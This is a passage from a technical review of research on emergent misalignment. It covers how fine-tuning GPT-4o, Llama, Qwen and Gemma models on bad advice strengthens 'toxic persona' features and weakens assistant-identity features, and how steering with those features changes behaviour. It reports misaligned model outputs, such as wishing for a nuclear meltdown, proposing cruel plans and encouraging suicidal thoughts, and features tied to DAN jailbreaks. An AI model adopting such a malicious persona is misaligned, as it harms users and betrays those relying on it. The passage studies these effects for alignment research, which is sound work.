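Wang and colleagues' explanation resembles the persona selection model. They propose that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a malicious character learned in pre-training, because strengthening it makes those answers more probable. The character's other bad habits then appear in fields that the fine-tuning data never covered.

Strong evidence supports the claim that the features come from pre-training. The SAE learned latent #10 from the base model, and the latent is active on recognisable types of web text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) also found similar features in four open-weight models. It is less certain whether latent #10 represents a character or hostile speech. Researchers could test this by comparing passages where a polite villain says nothing offensive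 with passages where a neutral narrator describes violence. A feature for a character should be more active on the villain's words.

The claim that strengthening the persona helps the model learn the bad answers is one that Wang and colleagues tested directly. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which for an answer with $T$ tokens is

$$L=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

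The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each token of the answer. If the model gives every token of a bad answer a probability of 0.20, the loss is $-\ln 0.20$, or about 1.61. If steering raises each probability to 0.25, the loss falls to about 1.39.

When the researchers steered the original GPT-4o with latent #10, the loss fell on every dataset of incorrect advice and rose on almost every dataset of correct advice. Activating this one feature, with no other change to the model, was enough to make the bad answers more likely. The change in loss also predicted whether a dataset contained bad advice. On a measure where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 for individual examples and 0.91 when averaged over 6,000 examples.

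This shows that the persona could help in training, but not that the model has to use it. A model could instead learn to give bad advice only about cars. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why this might not happen. In its comparison, general misalignment reached a lower loss than narrow misalignment and was less sensitive to small disturbances, so it may be an easier way to fit the data.

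The timing is harder to reconcile with a simple version of the explanation, in which models learn to write insecure code mainly by adopting a malicious persona. If that were so, the skill and the broad misalignment should appear together. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models master the narrow task before they become broadly misaligned. In one example, a model trained on insecure code for 8 updates instead of 40 had learned the task but remained aligned. Wang and colleagues also observed that, as they increased the share of insecure code in the training data, models began to write more of it slightly before they became broadly misaligned. The persona feature may still rise early and affect other answers only after passing some threshold, as the results at 5% bad data suggest. Tracking latent #10 after every few updates could show whether it does.

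Some evidence suggests that the apparent intent behind the data matters from the first update. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that, in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the first update on insecure code favoured misaligned answers about 7% more than the first update on the same code with an educational purpose. But ordinary chat data pushed the model towards misalignment even more strongly on a comparable measure. Intent therefore had a consistent but small effect, and something else caused most of the initial push.

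Finally, the persona has to be the reason the misalignment is broad. The steering results support this, because adding one direction makes GPT-4o misbehave on many subjects and subtracting it makes several different fine-tuned models behave better. But latent #10 doesn't increase false statements, and subtracting it leaves some misalignment in the model trained on bad legal advice, so the explanation works better with several features than with one.

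Dubiński and colleagues note that after fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on the standard questions and 65% of the time when the prompts resembled the coding data. A model can apparently learn when to adopt a malicious persona, as well as how strongly. An average over 44 prompts can therefore hide large differences between situations, both in the behaviour and in the activity of latent #10.

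Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters apart. They asked models from four families, including GPT-4o, to answer questionnaires in different roles. After harmful fine-tuning, the answers were more extreme and less consistent within each role. In Qwen3-235B, the activations for different roles also varied along fewer dimensions. A stronger malicious persona could explain these results, since it might affect every role and make them more alike. But if the damage came first, the malicious behaviour could partly result from losing the distinctions that normally keep such characters out of the assistant's answers.

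### Why this was a favourable case

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they already knew what they were looking for. The misaligned behaviour was frequent, a grader could recognise it easily, and prompts that produced it already existed. Ranking the latents on the training data removes the need for those prompts at the start, but someone must still decide which behaviour to measure in the steering stage. An unknown problem that appears once in 10,000 conversations would be much harder to find this way.

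The fine-tuning was also brief and narrow, so misalignment was likely to be among the largest changes inside the model. Ordinary post-training is longer and changes many behaviours at once, so the method's success with GPT-4o doesn't show that it could explain a complete post-training run.

Because the dictionary came from the base model, it could not reveal a new feature created by fine-tuning. Such a feature might explain the misalignment that remains in the legal-advice model after negative steering. Other latents in the dictionary might also explain it, as might the limit on how strongly the researchers could steer without making the answers incoherent. Wang and colleagues selected ten latents, and restoring them all to their original activity at once would narrow down the cause. If much of the misalignment remained, its cause would have to lie outside those ten.

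## The assistant persona feature that weakens in misaligned GPT-4o models

The search that found latent #10, the toxic persona, covered only latents that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. In December 2025, Tom Dupré la Tour of OpenAI reported on the 1,000 latents in the same ranking whose activity had fallen most. Several of them could make misaligned models behave well again.

These latents have negative numbers, so latent #-1 had the largest decrease and latent #-2 the second largest. Because the aim was to find something the misaligned models had lost, the steering test ran in reverse. Dupré la Tour added each latent to the misaligned models, at the same strength as in the first round of the earlier search, and measured how far their misalignment scores fell. The ten latents with the strongest effect were:

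| Latent | Text where it is most active | Words closest to its direction |
|---|---|---|
| #-1 | Instructional and consumer-oriented explanations | "Generally", "Suggestions", "Depends" |
| #-66 | Sad news, such as obituaries | "tragic", "unfortunately", "devastating" |
| #-348 | The answer label in question-and-answer text | "Answer", "reply", "theoretically" |
| #-278 | Line breaks and the start of the answer in such text | Mostly names and fragments |
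| #-75 | Quotations in news and official announcements | "resilient", "reflective", "neutral" |
| #-505 | Directive advice and recommendations | "responsibly", "reasonable", "respectfully" |
| #-135 | Planning advice and risk assessment | "reportedly", "allegedly", "purported" |
| #-950 | Lifestyle advice | "dignity", "ethical", "sustainable" |
| #-860 | Supportive advice from peers | "Suggestions", "temporary" |
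| #-249 | Legal, financial and regulatory documents | "unidentified", "packages", "tracking" |

Seven of the ten concern explaining, answering or advising, which post-training taught GPT-4o to do. The other three, which concern sad news, official quotations and regulatory documents, fit this description less well.

As with the latents that became more active, the size of the change is generally a poor guide to the effect. Latents #-860 and #-950 rank near the bottom of the 1,000 candidates by size of decrease. Latent #-1 is an exception because it has both the largest decrease and the strongest effect. If the two rankings were unrelated, the chance of the same latent topping both would be one in 1,000.

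### Latent #-1

Adding latent #-1 brought the misalignment score below 1% in every misaligned model tested, and fewer than 1% of the answers were incoherent. All the other re-aligning latents made the answers less coherent. Refusals can't explain the low scores, because the grader discards them. But the score measures malice, so a model that politely gives mistaken advice about car repairs can still score low. The result doesn't show whether steering also stopped the models from giving the bad advice they had learned.

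The steering also adds a fixed amount of the direction, which may be much more than fine-tuning removed. Adding the direction can suppress misalignment, but this doesn't prove that its weakening caused the misalignment.

Wang and colleagues reported an early version of this work in an appendix added to their paper in August 2025. They showed that the change in latent #-1 separates the misaligned models from those trained on correct advice. GPT-4o wrote both kinds of advice in reply to the same questions, so the decrease must come from something about the bad answers rather than from fine-tuning in general.

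Several observations connect the latent with the assistant. In conversations, it is most active on the last of the three tokens that open the assistant's message, where it is also the most active latent in the dictionary. It is slightly active on "ChatGPT" in the system prompt, on "you" in the user's message and on many tokens of the reply. In web text, it is most active on instructional prose, which reminded Dupré la Tour of ChatGPT's default tone.

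He also had GPT-4o answer the same questions once as the assistant and once as a user. Latent #-1 ranked ninth among the latents more active in the assistant's answers. This is weaker evidence than the result for the opening token, because the two sets of answers probably differ in style as well as speaker. Giving the model identical text in both roles, as Li and colleagues did in their study of the self-index, would isolate the effect of the role.

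Steering also changes the style of the answers. GPT-5 compared answers steered in the two directions and described them as "clear, neutral, practical advice" when the latent was added and "creative, abstract, and whimsical" when it was subtracted.

### Why subtracting these latents does little

Losing latent #-1 may not be enough to make a model malicious. If it were, subtracting the latent from the original GPT-4o should cause misalignment, but many of the latents that best re-align misaligned models have little ability to misalign the original. (The August appendix said that they had none.) The misaligned persona latents, such as #10, can do both.

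Dupré la Tour concludes that the persona latents cause misalignment, while the assistant latents protect against it. On this view, subtracting an assistant latent from an aligned model removes a protection, but the model has no misalignment for that latent to suppress.

Some of the asymmetry probably comes from how the researchers chose the latents. They selected the persona latents for how well they misalign a healthy model, and the assistant latents for how well they re-align a misaligned one. A latent chosen for an extreme result on one test will usually do less well on another. Wang and colleagues mention this bias when they note that the assistant latents re-align models better than negative steering with the persona latents does. Running both tests on all 2,000 candidates would remove its effect on the asymmetry.

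The rest of the asymmetry doesn't require two kinds of feature. Suppose three characters compete to write each answer: the Assistant, a whimsical writer and a villain. Each has a weight $w$, and the villain's share of the answers is

$$P(\text{villain})=\frac{w_{\text{villain}}}{w_{\text{Assistant}}+w_{\text{whimsical}}+w_{\text{villain}}}.$$

In a healthy model, let the weights be 96 for the Assistant, 3.9 for the whimsical writer and 0.1 for the villain. In a misaligned model, let them be 40, 10 and 50. If steering multiplies or divides one weight by 1,000, the villain's share changes as follows (all the numbers are made up):

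| Steering | Healthy model | Misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 50% |
| Away from the Assistant | 2.4% | Not needed for the comparison |
| Towards the Assistant | Not needed for the comparison | 0.1% |
| Towards the villain | 50% | Not needed for the comparison |
| Away from the villain | Not needed for the comparison | 0.1% |

The observed asymmetry appears even though every intervention here changes one character's weight in the same way. When the Assistant's weight falls in the healthy model, the whimsical writer becomes dominant because it was the strongest alternative. Subtracting latent #-1 changed GPT-4o's answers in the same way.

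The competition account also implies that losing the Assistant persona is more dangerous when the conversation favours a harmful alternative. In a possible example from Lu and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the Assistant during a long conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress, and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Capping the model's activations along the Assistant Axis reduced the harm. The Assistant Axis is a different direction in a different model, but the result suggests that an assistant feature could matter more than the tests on aligned GPT-4o indicate.

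Dupré la Tour speculates that training a model to adopt any new persona, harmful or not, involves suppressing the default one. Danilov and colleagues' role-playing results support this only in part. A new role often weakened the Assistant's identity features, but the model kept some of the Assistant's manners, such as comforting the user.

### Losing the Assistant or gaining a villain

Tagade and colleagues regard emergent misalignment as the breakdown of the model's aligned character rather than the adoption of a coherent evil one. Most of their misaligned models gave many different accounts of who they were, which would be unexpected if each had adopted a single new persona.

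If the original character protects a model, strengthening it beforehand should limit the damage from harmful fine-tuning. Tagade and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to pick out its own summaries from pairs, then fine-tuned it on unpopular aesthetic preferences, which normally makes it misaligned. Training it first to recognize its summaries lowered all four of their measures of misalignment. Training it first on correct advice or general knowledge also lowered average misalignment, but made at least one measure worse. Correct medical advice worked better than summary recognition for one of the other models on one dataset. Training with random labels, which confuses a model about which summaries are its own, made later misalignment worse.

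These results support the idea that a model's sense of its own character helps protect it from misalignment, although the study didn't measure any assistant feature. The asymmetry in GPT-4o is a problem for the view that losing the Assistant alone explains misalignment, because weakening the Assistant should then be enough to cause it. A defender could reply that one latent is only a small part of the Assistant and that other features may compensate for its loss, as they seemed to in Gemma 3 4B.

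To try to distinguish between the two accounts, Costa and Vicente propose fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to preserve its original questionnaire answers in a range of assigned roles. If the Assistant still moved towards harmful characters while the other roles stayed distinct and stable, misalignment would not require a general breakdown of the model's personas.

The GPT-4o results suggest that the two changes happen together. Vetter and colleagues found the same combination in open-weight models, where harmful fine-tuning strengthened jailbreak-persona features and weakened assistant-identity features.

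### A persona, a tone or an answer format

The name "assistant persona" is an interpretation. In the December list of latents, Dupré la Tour labels latent #-1 "explanatory content", which describes the latent's web examples without mentioning a character. Perhaps the latent sets a calm, practical tone that makes villainous speeches unlikely.

The rest of the list gives some support to this reading. Obituaries, official announcements and regulatory documents have little to do with a helpful assistant, but they are all sober in tone, and their latents also re-align misaligned models. A later search, in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupré la Tour and Mossing, 2025), also points to tone. It selected latents by their estimated contribution to bad answers instead of by the change in their activity. The strongest was a "provocative" latent, most active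 on long, heated political arguments. Adding it to an aligned model raised misalignment by 53 percentage points. In a separate case, it made a model more likely to endorse users' beliefs when it shouldn't. A neutral tone may well suppress malicious answers if an inflammatory tone can produce them.

However, tone alone does not easily explain the bad advice itself. The subtly wrong answers in the training data were calm and fairly technical, yet they caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones. A model can recommend something harmful in the neutral tone of a consumer guide. Steering models trained on subtly wrong advice would therefore be a useful test, especially if graders scored accuracy and malice separately. If the feature represents tone, steering with it should make the answers sound calmer but leave much of the harmful content in place.

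Another possibility is that bad-advice training makes the model treat its reply less like the answer in a reference text and more like dialogue in a story. This would explain why several answer and advice latents weaken together. Latents #-348 and #-278 respond where an answer begins in a document, and latent #-1 peaks just before the assistant's reply.

If latent #-1 tracked only format, it should be about equally active when the model answers the same questions as a user, but it is more active when the model answers as the assistant. Its slight activity on "ChatGPT" and "you" is also hard to explain by tone or format, because those tokens come before the model's answer. The evidence favours a feature that combines the assistant's role with its usual way of writing. The two may be hard to separate in GPT-4o because post-training taught them together.

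### An old feature on a template token

The dictionary was trained on GPT-4o's base model processing ordinary documents, in which latent #-1 responds to instructional prose. In the chat model, the same latent activates most strongly on a chat-template token. The base model presumably saw that token rarely or never, so post-training probably taught the model to activate an existing direction there.

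A crosscoder could easily have made this look like a new feature by learning a chat-only latent for the template token. Some of Gemma 2 2B's chat-only latents that fire mainly on template tokens may have arisen in a similar way.

The fixed dictionary has the opposite weakness, because it can make a new direction look like an old one. Suppose post-training created a new direction for the start of the assistant's turn, with a cosine similarity of 0.4 to latent #-1. At strength 10, the new direction would contribute 4 units along latent #-1's direction, which could activate the latent even if the chat model wasn't using the old concept. Steering doesn't fully rule this out, since adding latent #-1 would also push the activations partway along the new direction.

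But the latent responds to practical explanations in web text, and adding it makes GPT-4o write practical advice. This match would be less likely if the latent only happened to overlap with an unrelated new direction, so post-training more likely reused an existing feature. It may also have created some new features that the dictionary could not show.

Running GPT-4o's base model on plain-text dialogues labelled "User:" and "Assistant:" would help to show how latent #-1 became linked to the start of the assistant's turn. If the latent were already active where the assistant's reply begins, post-training may only have attached an existing signal to a new token. If it were active only once the reply had become instructional, post-training would have made the start of the assistant's turn a new cue for instructional writing.

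## Persona features in open-weight models and the pre-training text behind them

Outside researchers can't inspect GPT-4o's activations, but they can run a similar search on models with public weights. Arditi and Chen (2025) did this in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, using two small chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They did the work in May 2025 and stopped when they learned of OpenAI's study.

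They fine-tuned both models on bad medical advice, then compared each with its original at a single position, the last template token before the reply. They chose it because it carries a lot of information about the coming answer. At this token they averaged the activations over a set of medical questions, before and after fine-tuning, and measured how closely the change pointed along each feature's direction:

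$$\boldsymbol{\delta}=\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{after}}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{before}},\qquad s_j=\frac{\boldsymbol{\delta}\cdot\mathbf{d}_j}{\|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|\,\|\mathbf{d}_j\|}.$$

Each model's SAE had 131,072 features, and the 200 with the highest $s_j$ became candidates. To see which mattered, Arditi and Chen steered with each one while the model answered 32 multiple-choice questions, such as whether to keep a lost wallet with $500 in it. They also read the text that activates each feature, using labels written by Claude as an aid. From this they picked ten features per model, at layer 11 of Llama and layer 15 of Qwen.

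The highest $s_j$ among Llama's ten is 0.134. This is well above chance, since two random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. But that feature accounts for only $0.134^2$, or 1.8%, of the squared length of the change, so no single persona feature describes most of what fine-tuning changed at this token.

Steering with some of the features produced recognisable characters:

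| Feature | Text where it is most active | What the steered model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 87027 | Jailbreaks that ask for an evil version of the DAN character | It wishes for a nuclear meltdown |
| Llama 16205 | Gaslighting and abusive relationships | As ruler of the world, it would isolate anyone who disobeys |
| Llama 110281 | Requests for nonsense | It suggests making money by folding a paper clip 17 times |
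| Qwen 129593 | Cruelty and torture | It describes enjoying other people's suffering |

Other features in the two sets respond to sarcasm, scams and fictional villains such as Sauron. The overlap with GPT-4o's features is considerable, given that the models, dictionaries and ranking methods all differ.

Arditi and Chen also set the ten features to zero at a single layer of the misaligned models. This made misaligned answers markedly less common and left the text coherent, though some misalignment remained. Zeroing is gentler than the negative steering on GPT-4o because it can remove a feature's activity but can't push the activation past zero. The features were also fairly stable. Across three fine-tuning runs of Llama with different random seeds, 145 of the top 200 features were the same, including all ten selected ones. Five of Qwen's ten appeared in all three of its runs.

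Many of these features also became stronger after fine-tuning on good medical advice, though less than after fine-tuning on bad advice. This puzzled the researchers, who guessed, with very little confidence, that chat models normally suppress these features and that any further fine-tuning weakens that suppression slightly. Whatever the reason, comparing a model fine-tuned on bad advice with the original model doesn't separate the effect of the bad advice from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

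### Four models with matched controls

Vetter and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing two fine-tuned copies of each model. They trained one copy on subtly harmful answers and the other on good answers in the same field, so changes caused by the field or by fine-tuning itself should largely cancel out. They did this for medicine, law and security, with 5,400 training examples per field, all written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models were the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

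Vetter and colleagues measured misalignment with eight open-ended questions and 30 answers to each. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The harmful fine-tunes gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. The good fine-tunes did so at most 0.42% of the time, or one answer in 240. A language model is an imperfect judge, but they cite an earlier study by Nikita Afonin and colleagues, in which a judge of the same design agreed with two human annotators on 91% and 93% of answers.

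To find the features responsible, they ranked all the features using the same method and 44 prompts as the GPT-4o study, but compared the harmful copy with the good one. They then read the labels of the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most. Most had no obvious connection to alignment and concerned the structure of a conversation, the layout of a prompt or particular tokens. Among the rest, the same themes recurred in every model. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, while features for refusals, responses to a crisis, empathetic language and the assistant's identity became less active.

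The matched controls make this pattern more convincing than a comparison with the original model would. But the pattern still depends on labels that language models wrote and on how the researchers sorted the features by hand.

### Steering the selected features

From the labels, Vetter and colleagues chose between 25 and 39 features per model and added each one to a copy trained on good answers. About 20% of them produced misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of the answers incoherent. The strongest in each model were:

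| Model | Misaligned answers after harmful fine-tuning | Strongest feature | Misaligned answers when steered with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 25–35% | Requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17–28% | Villainous declarations of power | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23–27% | Grandiose, propagandistic praise | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21–27% | The view that the end justifies the means | 16% |

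Feature 16410 in Gemma 3 closely resembles latent #10 in GPT-4o. When steered with this feature, the model introduces itself as a "harmful assistant" and proposes cruel plans, sometimes with a disclaimer that they are hypothetical. In Gemma 2, three features each passed 30%, and each gave a different kind of answer to the same question. One produced fantasies of being worshipped, another strict rules for men and women, and the third calls to collective action. Gemma 2, like GPT-4o, can therefore be misaligned in several ways.

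The size of a feature's shift did not predict how much misalignment steering with it produced. Gemma 2's feature for sarcastic praise was among the five largest increases in all three fields, but steering with it produced misalignment in only 10% of answers. The feature for villainous declarations ranked 74th, 174th and 330th, so a researcher who examined only the largest changes would have missed it, but steering with it produced misalignment in 36% of answers.

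Steering disturbs a model, so almost any feature might produce some bad answers. To test this, Vetter and colleagues steered each of three models with 50 features drawn at random from its top 200. At each feature's best setting, the average misalignment rate was 0.06% in Gemma 2 and Llama, or about seven of 12,000 answers per model, and 0.20% in Qwen. The selected features averaged 4.63% in Gemma 2, 2.22% in Llama and 3.28% in Qwen. The labels are therefore a useful guide to what a feature will do. Gemma 3 was not part of this baseline, so the most striking result, the 62%, has no random comparison. The baseline also doesn't rule out an important feature with an innocuous label, because nobody steered with most of the 200.

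### Llama's role-claims feature

Subtracting the same features can reduce misalignment, but the features that cause the most misalignment are not always the most effective to subtract. Subtracting the feature for villainous declarations cut Gemma 2's misalignment rate to below 1% in all three fields. The feature for rules about men and women caused misalignment almost as often, yet subtracting it left rates between 10% and 15%. In Gemma 3, a feature for science-fiction scenarios about AI and space colonies caused little misalignment (4%), but subtracting it cut the medical model's rate from 35% to 4%. Vetter and colleagues suggest that subtraction works when the feature matches how that particular model became misaligned.

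Another experiment restored features that harmful fine-tuning had weakened. One of these, feature 78397 in Llama, is labeled "Assistant role-claims". Restoring it cut the medical model's misalignment rate from 22.92% (55 of 240 answers) to 1.67% (4 of 240). The feature closely parallels latent #-1 in GPT-4o, which suggests that losing the assistant persona is a regular part of emergent misalignment.

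As with latent #-1, a low score doesn't show that the model has stopped giving bad advice. The questions include what the model would wish for and what it would do as ruler of the world. If the model replies that it is only an AI and has no wishes, the judge has nothing harmful to grade.

Suppressing the villain character may not require a feature for the assistant's identity. Adding back a feature for safety warnings in Qwen brought the medical model's rate to 2.50%, and adding back one for polite expressions of uncertainty in Gemma 2 brought it to 1.25%, though neither feature is labeled as a role. Perhaps several parts of the assistant's usual manner can each suppress the villain. This would be consistent with competition between characters, which could explain the GPT-4o results.

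### Tracing the features to web documents

If persona features come from pre-training, some of the text behind them should be recognisable. The pre-training data of these four models is secret, so Vetter and colleagues instead sampled one million web pages, spread evenly over 24 topics, from the open corpus behind the OLMo 3 models. They ran the pages through each model and ranked them by the average activation of each of 23 features that had caused misalignment. For each feature, they treated the top 1,000 pages as representative.

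Some features activated on pages about dark fictional characters, many of them on fan sites. Feature 16410 in Gemma 3 was the clearest case. Others activated on pages about domination and control, including first-person accounts of abuse and reports of vigilantes who present their violence as self-defence. Sarcasm features were most active on mocking blogs and opinion pieces about all sorts of subjects.

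These features aren't simply villain personas. Llama's feature 16205 also responds to educational material about abusive relationships, where the writer condemns the abuser, so it may represent the subject of coercive control, whoever is speaking. The assistant starts to speak as the one in control only when researchers add the feature to its activations.

A page can strongly activate a feature even if the model did not learn the feature from that page or others like it. For example, a feature learned from novels would also respond to blog posts about villains. As a partial check, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the top 1,000 pages for each feature. That feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases, and in eight its increase was among the 200 largest. Training on these pages can therefore strengthen the feature, as we would expect if similar pages had formed it.

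### Human-written pages and synthetic answers

Vetter and colleagues also tested whether the pages could make a model misaligned, not just strengthen a feature. They took the top 50,000 pages for each of three features, filtered them for quality, had a language model score them for harmful content and generated a question that each page might answer. They kept the 1,000 best question-and-page pairs.

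They used these pairs in two ways. In the first, GPT-4o-mini only removed web clutter and kept the author's content and tone. In the second, it treated the page as inspiration and wrote a new question and answer. They also ran both versions with random pages from the corpus. At the highest learning rate, with 1,000 examples, the results were:

| Training data | Gemma 2 9B: misaligned | Gemma 2 9B: incoherent | Gemma 3 27B: misaligned | Gemma 3 27B: incoherent |
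|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written pages chosen by feature | 2.3% | 73.3% | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Random human-written pages | 3.8% | 66.3% | 1.7% | 37.1% |
| Synthetic answers based on chosen pages | 6.3% | 16.3% | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| Synthetic answers based on random pages | 3.8% | 9.2% | 4.0% | 8.8% |

Training on the human-written pages mostly made the models incoherent. With a lower learning rate and fewer pages, both Gemma models stayed coherent, but fewer than 1% of their answers were misaligned. Training on the synthetic answers caused misalignment while leaving the models more coherent. After Gemma 2 was trained on synthetic answers based on the pages that activate Gemma 3's feature, 10.8% of its answers were misaligned, so the effect doesn't depend on quirks of one model's dictionary.

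After Gemma 3 was trained on synthetic answers based on chosen pages, 25 of its 240 answers were misaligned, compared with 19 of 480 for random pages, an odds ratio of 2.8. Over both Gemma models and two learning rates, the combined odds ratio is 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 3.5. That interval is probably too narrow, because the answers are repeated samples from eight questions and each condition had a single fine-tuning run.

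Vetter and colleagues conclude that the content of the pages contributes more to the misalignment than the synthetic format does. Their results support this for Gemma 3, where choosing pages by feature raised the misalignment rate from 4.0% to 10.4%. In Gemma 2, random pages already gave a rate of 3.8%, and choosing pages by feature added only 2.5 points and increased incoherence.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the chosen pages had also been selected for harmful content, while the random pages apparently had not. The extra misalignment could therefore come from that selection and have little to do with persona features. A fairer baseline would use pages that score equally high for harmful content but don't activate the features.

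### Format or phrasing

It is unclear why the human-written pages failed. One possible reason is that a web page makes an odd answer even after editing. Another is that it uses words the model would seldom generate. The presence of a question can't explain the difference, because both versions of the data paired a question with an answer.

Evidence from GPT-4o suggests that wording matters. Training on human-written answers had made the model incoherent and somewhat misaligned. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o lightly rewrite those answers and trained on the new versions, both problems shrank, although the changes were often barely visible. However, the Gemma models became more misaligned when trained on machine-written text. Both results make sense if familiar phrasing lets a model learn from an answer's content without disrupting how it writes. The GPT-4o datasets were mostly ordinary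 maths, code and general questions, so little misalignment remained, whereas the Gemma datasets were full of manipulation and cruelty, which the models learned.

How far misalignment spreads depends on the format of the training data as well as its harmful content. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, converted known harmful datasets from one format to another while keeping the content. For example, they turned bad medical advice into functions that return the same advice, and insecure code into conversational programming tips. The original datasets were already effective in their usual format, and converting them reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

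Turning insecure code into advice also made it less effective, so advice is not simply the more dangerous format, even though the test questions resemble requests for advice. Either the conversion itself weakens a dataset or the most effective format depends on the content.

A fairly simple experiment would separate the effects of format and phrasing. People would write harmful answers to ordinary questions in the direct style of an assistant, and a model would write a second set making the same points. Format would be the main cause if the human answers worked as well as the model's, and phrasing would be if the human answers again caused only incoherence. Vetter and colleagues suggest human-written versions of this kind as a next step.

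### Binding an old persona to the assistant role

Vetter and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation of their results, that fine-tuning binds a persona "formed in pre-training to the assistant role" rather than creating a new one. Before harmful fine-tuning, a chat model can write a villain's lines in a story but is very unlikely to use that voice once the template opens the assistant's turn. On this hypothesis, harmful fine-tuning mainly makes the voice more likely in that turn. A few thousand synthetic answers are enough because they only have to link the assistant to a character the model can already write. A web page about a villain gives the model more information about villains but does little to link them to the assistant.

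These dictionaries are not enough to establish the first half of the hypothesis, that the persona comes from pre-training. For Llama and Qwen, Vetter and colleagues used SAEs that Arditi and Chen had trained on the chat models. A feature in such an SAE existed before the harmful fine-tuning, but post-training could have created it. That is quite plausible for features that respond to DAN prompts, since safety training often includes jailbreaks. In a preliminary test, Arditi and Chen also found far fewer misalignment features in Llama with an SAE trained only on pre-training text. The GPT-4o features came from a base-model SAE trained on pre-training text, but that dictionary was 16 times as large.

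*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence by following four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through the training of OLMo 3 7B. At each of 17 checkpoints, the model continued descriptions of a character called Alex, who was harmful in one version and harmless in the other. The difference between the two versions' average activations gave a direction for the trait. A usable direction appeared after 0.22% of pre-training, and directions from early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model.

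These directions kept changing, however, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the direction at the end of pre-training. In a second model, Apertus 8B, directions for "evil" from most of pre-training had almost no effect on the chat version. The experiment also followed directions for whole traits, so it doesn't show when a particular feature such as 16410 formed. Still, the early direction's effect on the OLMo chat model would be hard to explain if post-training had built that model's representation of an evil character from scratch.

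The second half, the binding, is more speculative. It fits well with the finding that some pages strengthened a feature without producing coherent misalignment, because the model seems to have learned the content without applying it to the assistant. But the models trained on raw pages often produced text that looked like a web page, and a villain feature would be active in such text whether or not training had changed how the model represents the assistant.

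Measuring feature activity by position would be a better test. If fine-tuning binds a persona to the assistant, the persona's features should become more active from the start of the assistant's turn and change little in stories or in the user's messages. If fine-tuning strengthens the persona everywhere, the features should become more active in all three. Neither study's measurements can distinguish these cases, because Arditi and Chen looked only at the token before the reply and Vetter and colleagues averaged over the whole conversation.

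Li and colleagues found that misalignment after fine-tuning depends on how similar a prompt is to the training data, so a binding to the assistant role as a whole would also be too simple. The further a prompt was from the training data, measured in the model's activations before the harmful training, the less evil the answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead told four original models to be evil in the system prompt, the average correlation was close to zero, though in one of them, Olmo 3.1 32B, it was as strong as after fine-tuning. They take this as evidence against a general evil persona. It does count against a uniform change of character, but the same pattern would also appear if a model learned that the assistant is malicious when it answers certain kinds of question.

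The direct test of the pre-training half would be to remove the pages about villains and domination from the pre-training data, train a new model and then fine-tune it on bad advice. Vetter and colleagues could not afford this. In the closest existing experiment, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of text about AI in the pre-training data. One model's data had discussion of AI filtered out, and another's had extra text about well-behaved AI. All four models became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets, and no version of the pre-training data gave consistent protection.

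This suggests that stories about evil AI aren't the main source of the persona, which agrees with the web pages, where the villains were mostly human or fictional. Those villains presumably stayed in the filtered data, so the result doesn't rule out the binding hypothesis. A much harder test would use a model pre-trained on almost no text about cruel or manipulative people. If training on bad medical advice still gave its assistant a tyrannical persona, that persona would be very unlikely to have come from the pre-training text.

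## Tests of the persona explanation: new features, blocked features and other selection methods

Most of the persona features described so far came from dictionaries trained before the harmful fine-tuning, so those dictionaries could not include features that the fine-tuning created. A crosscoder trained on a chat model and its misaligned copy could reveal such features. But ordinary crosscoders might miss them, because they tend to learn latents shared by both models, and narrow fine-tuning changes the activations only slightly and on few tokens.

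### Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, changed the training objective to favour differences between the two models. They set aside 20% of the dictionary for shared latents, with a larger activity quota, and left the other 80% as non-shared latents. They then added a loss for the difference between the models' activations, which only the non-shared latents can reduce. With $N$ for the set of non-shared latents, this delta loss is

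$$\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}=\Big\|\big(\mathbf{h}^{\text{tuned}}-\mathbf{h}^{\text{orig}}\big)-\sum_{j\in N}f_j\big(\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{tuned}}-\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{orig}}\big)\Big\|^2.$$

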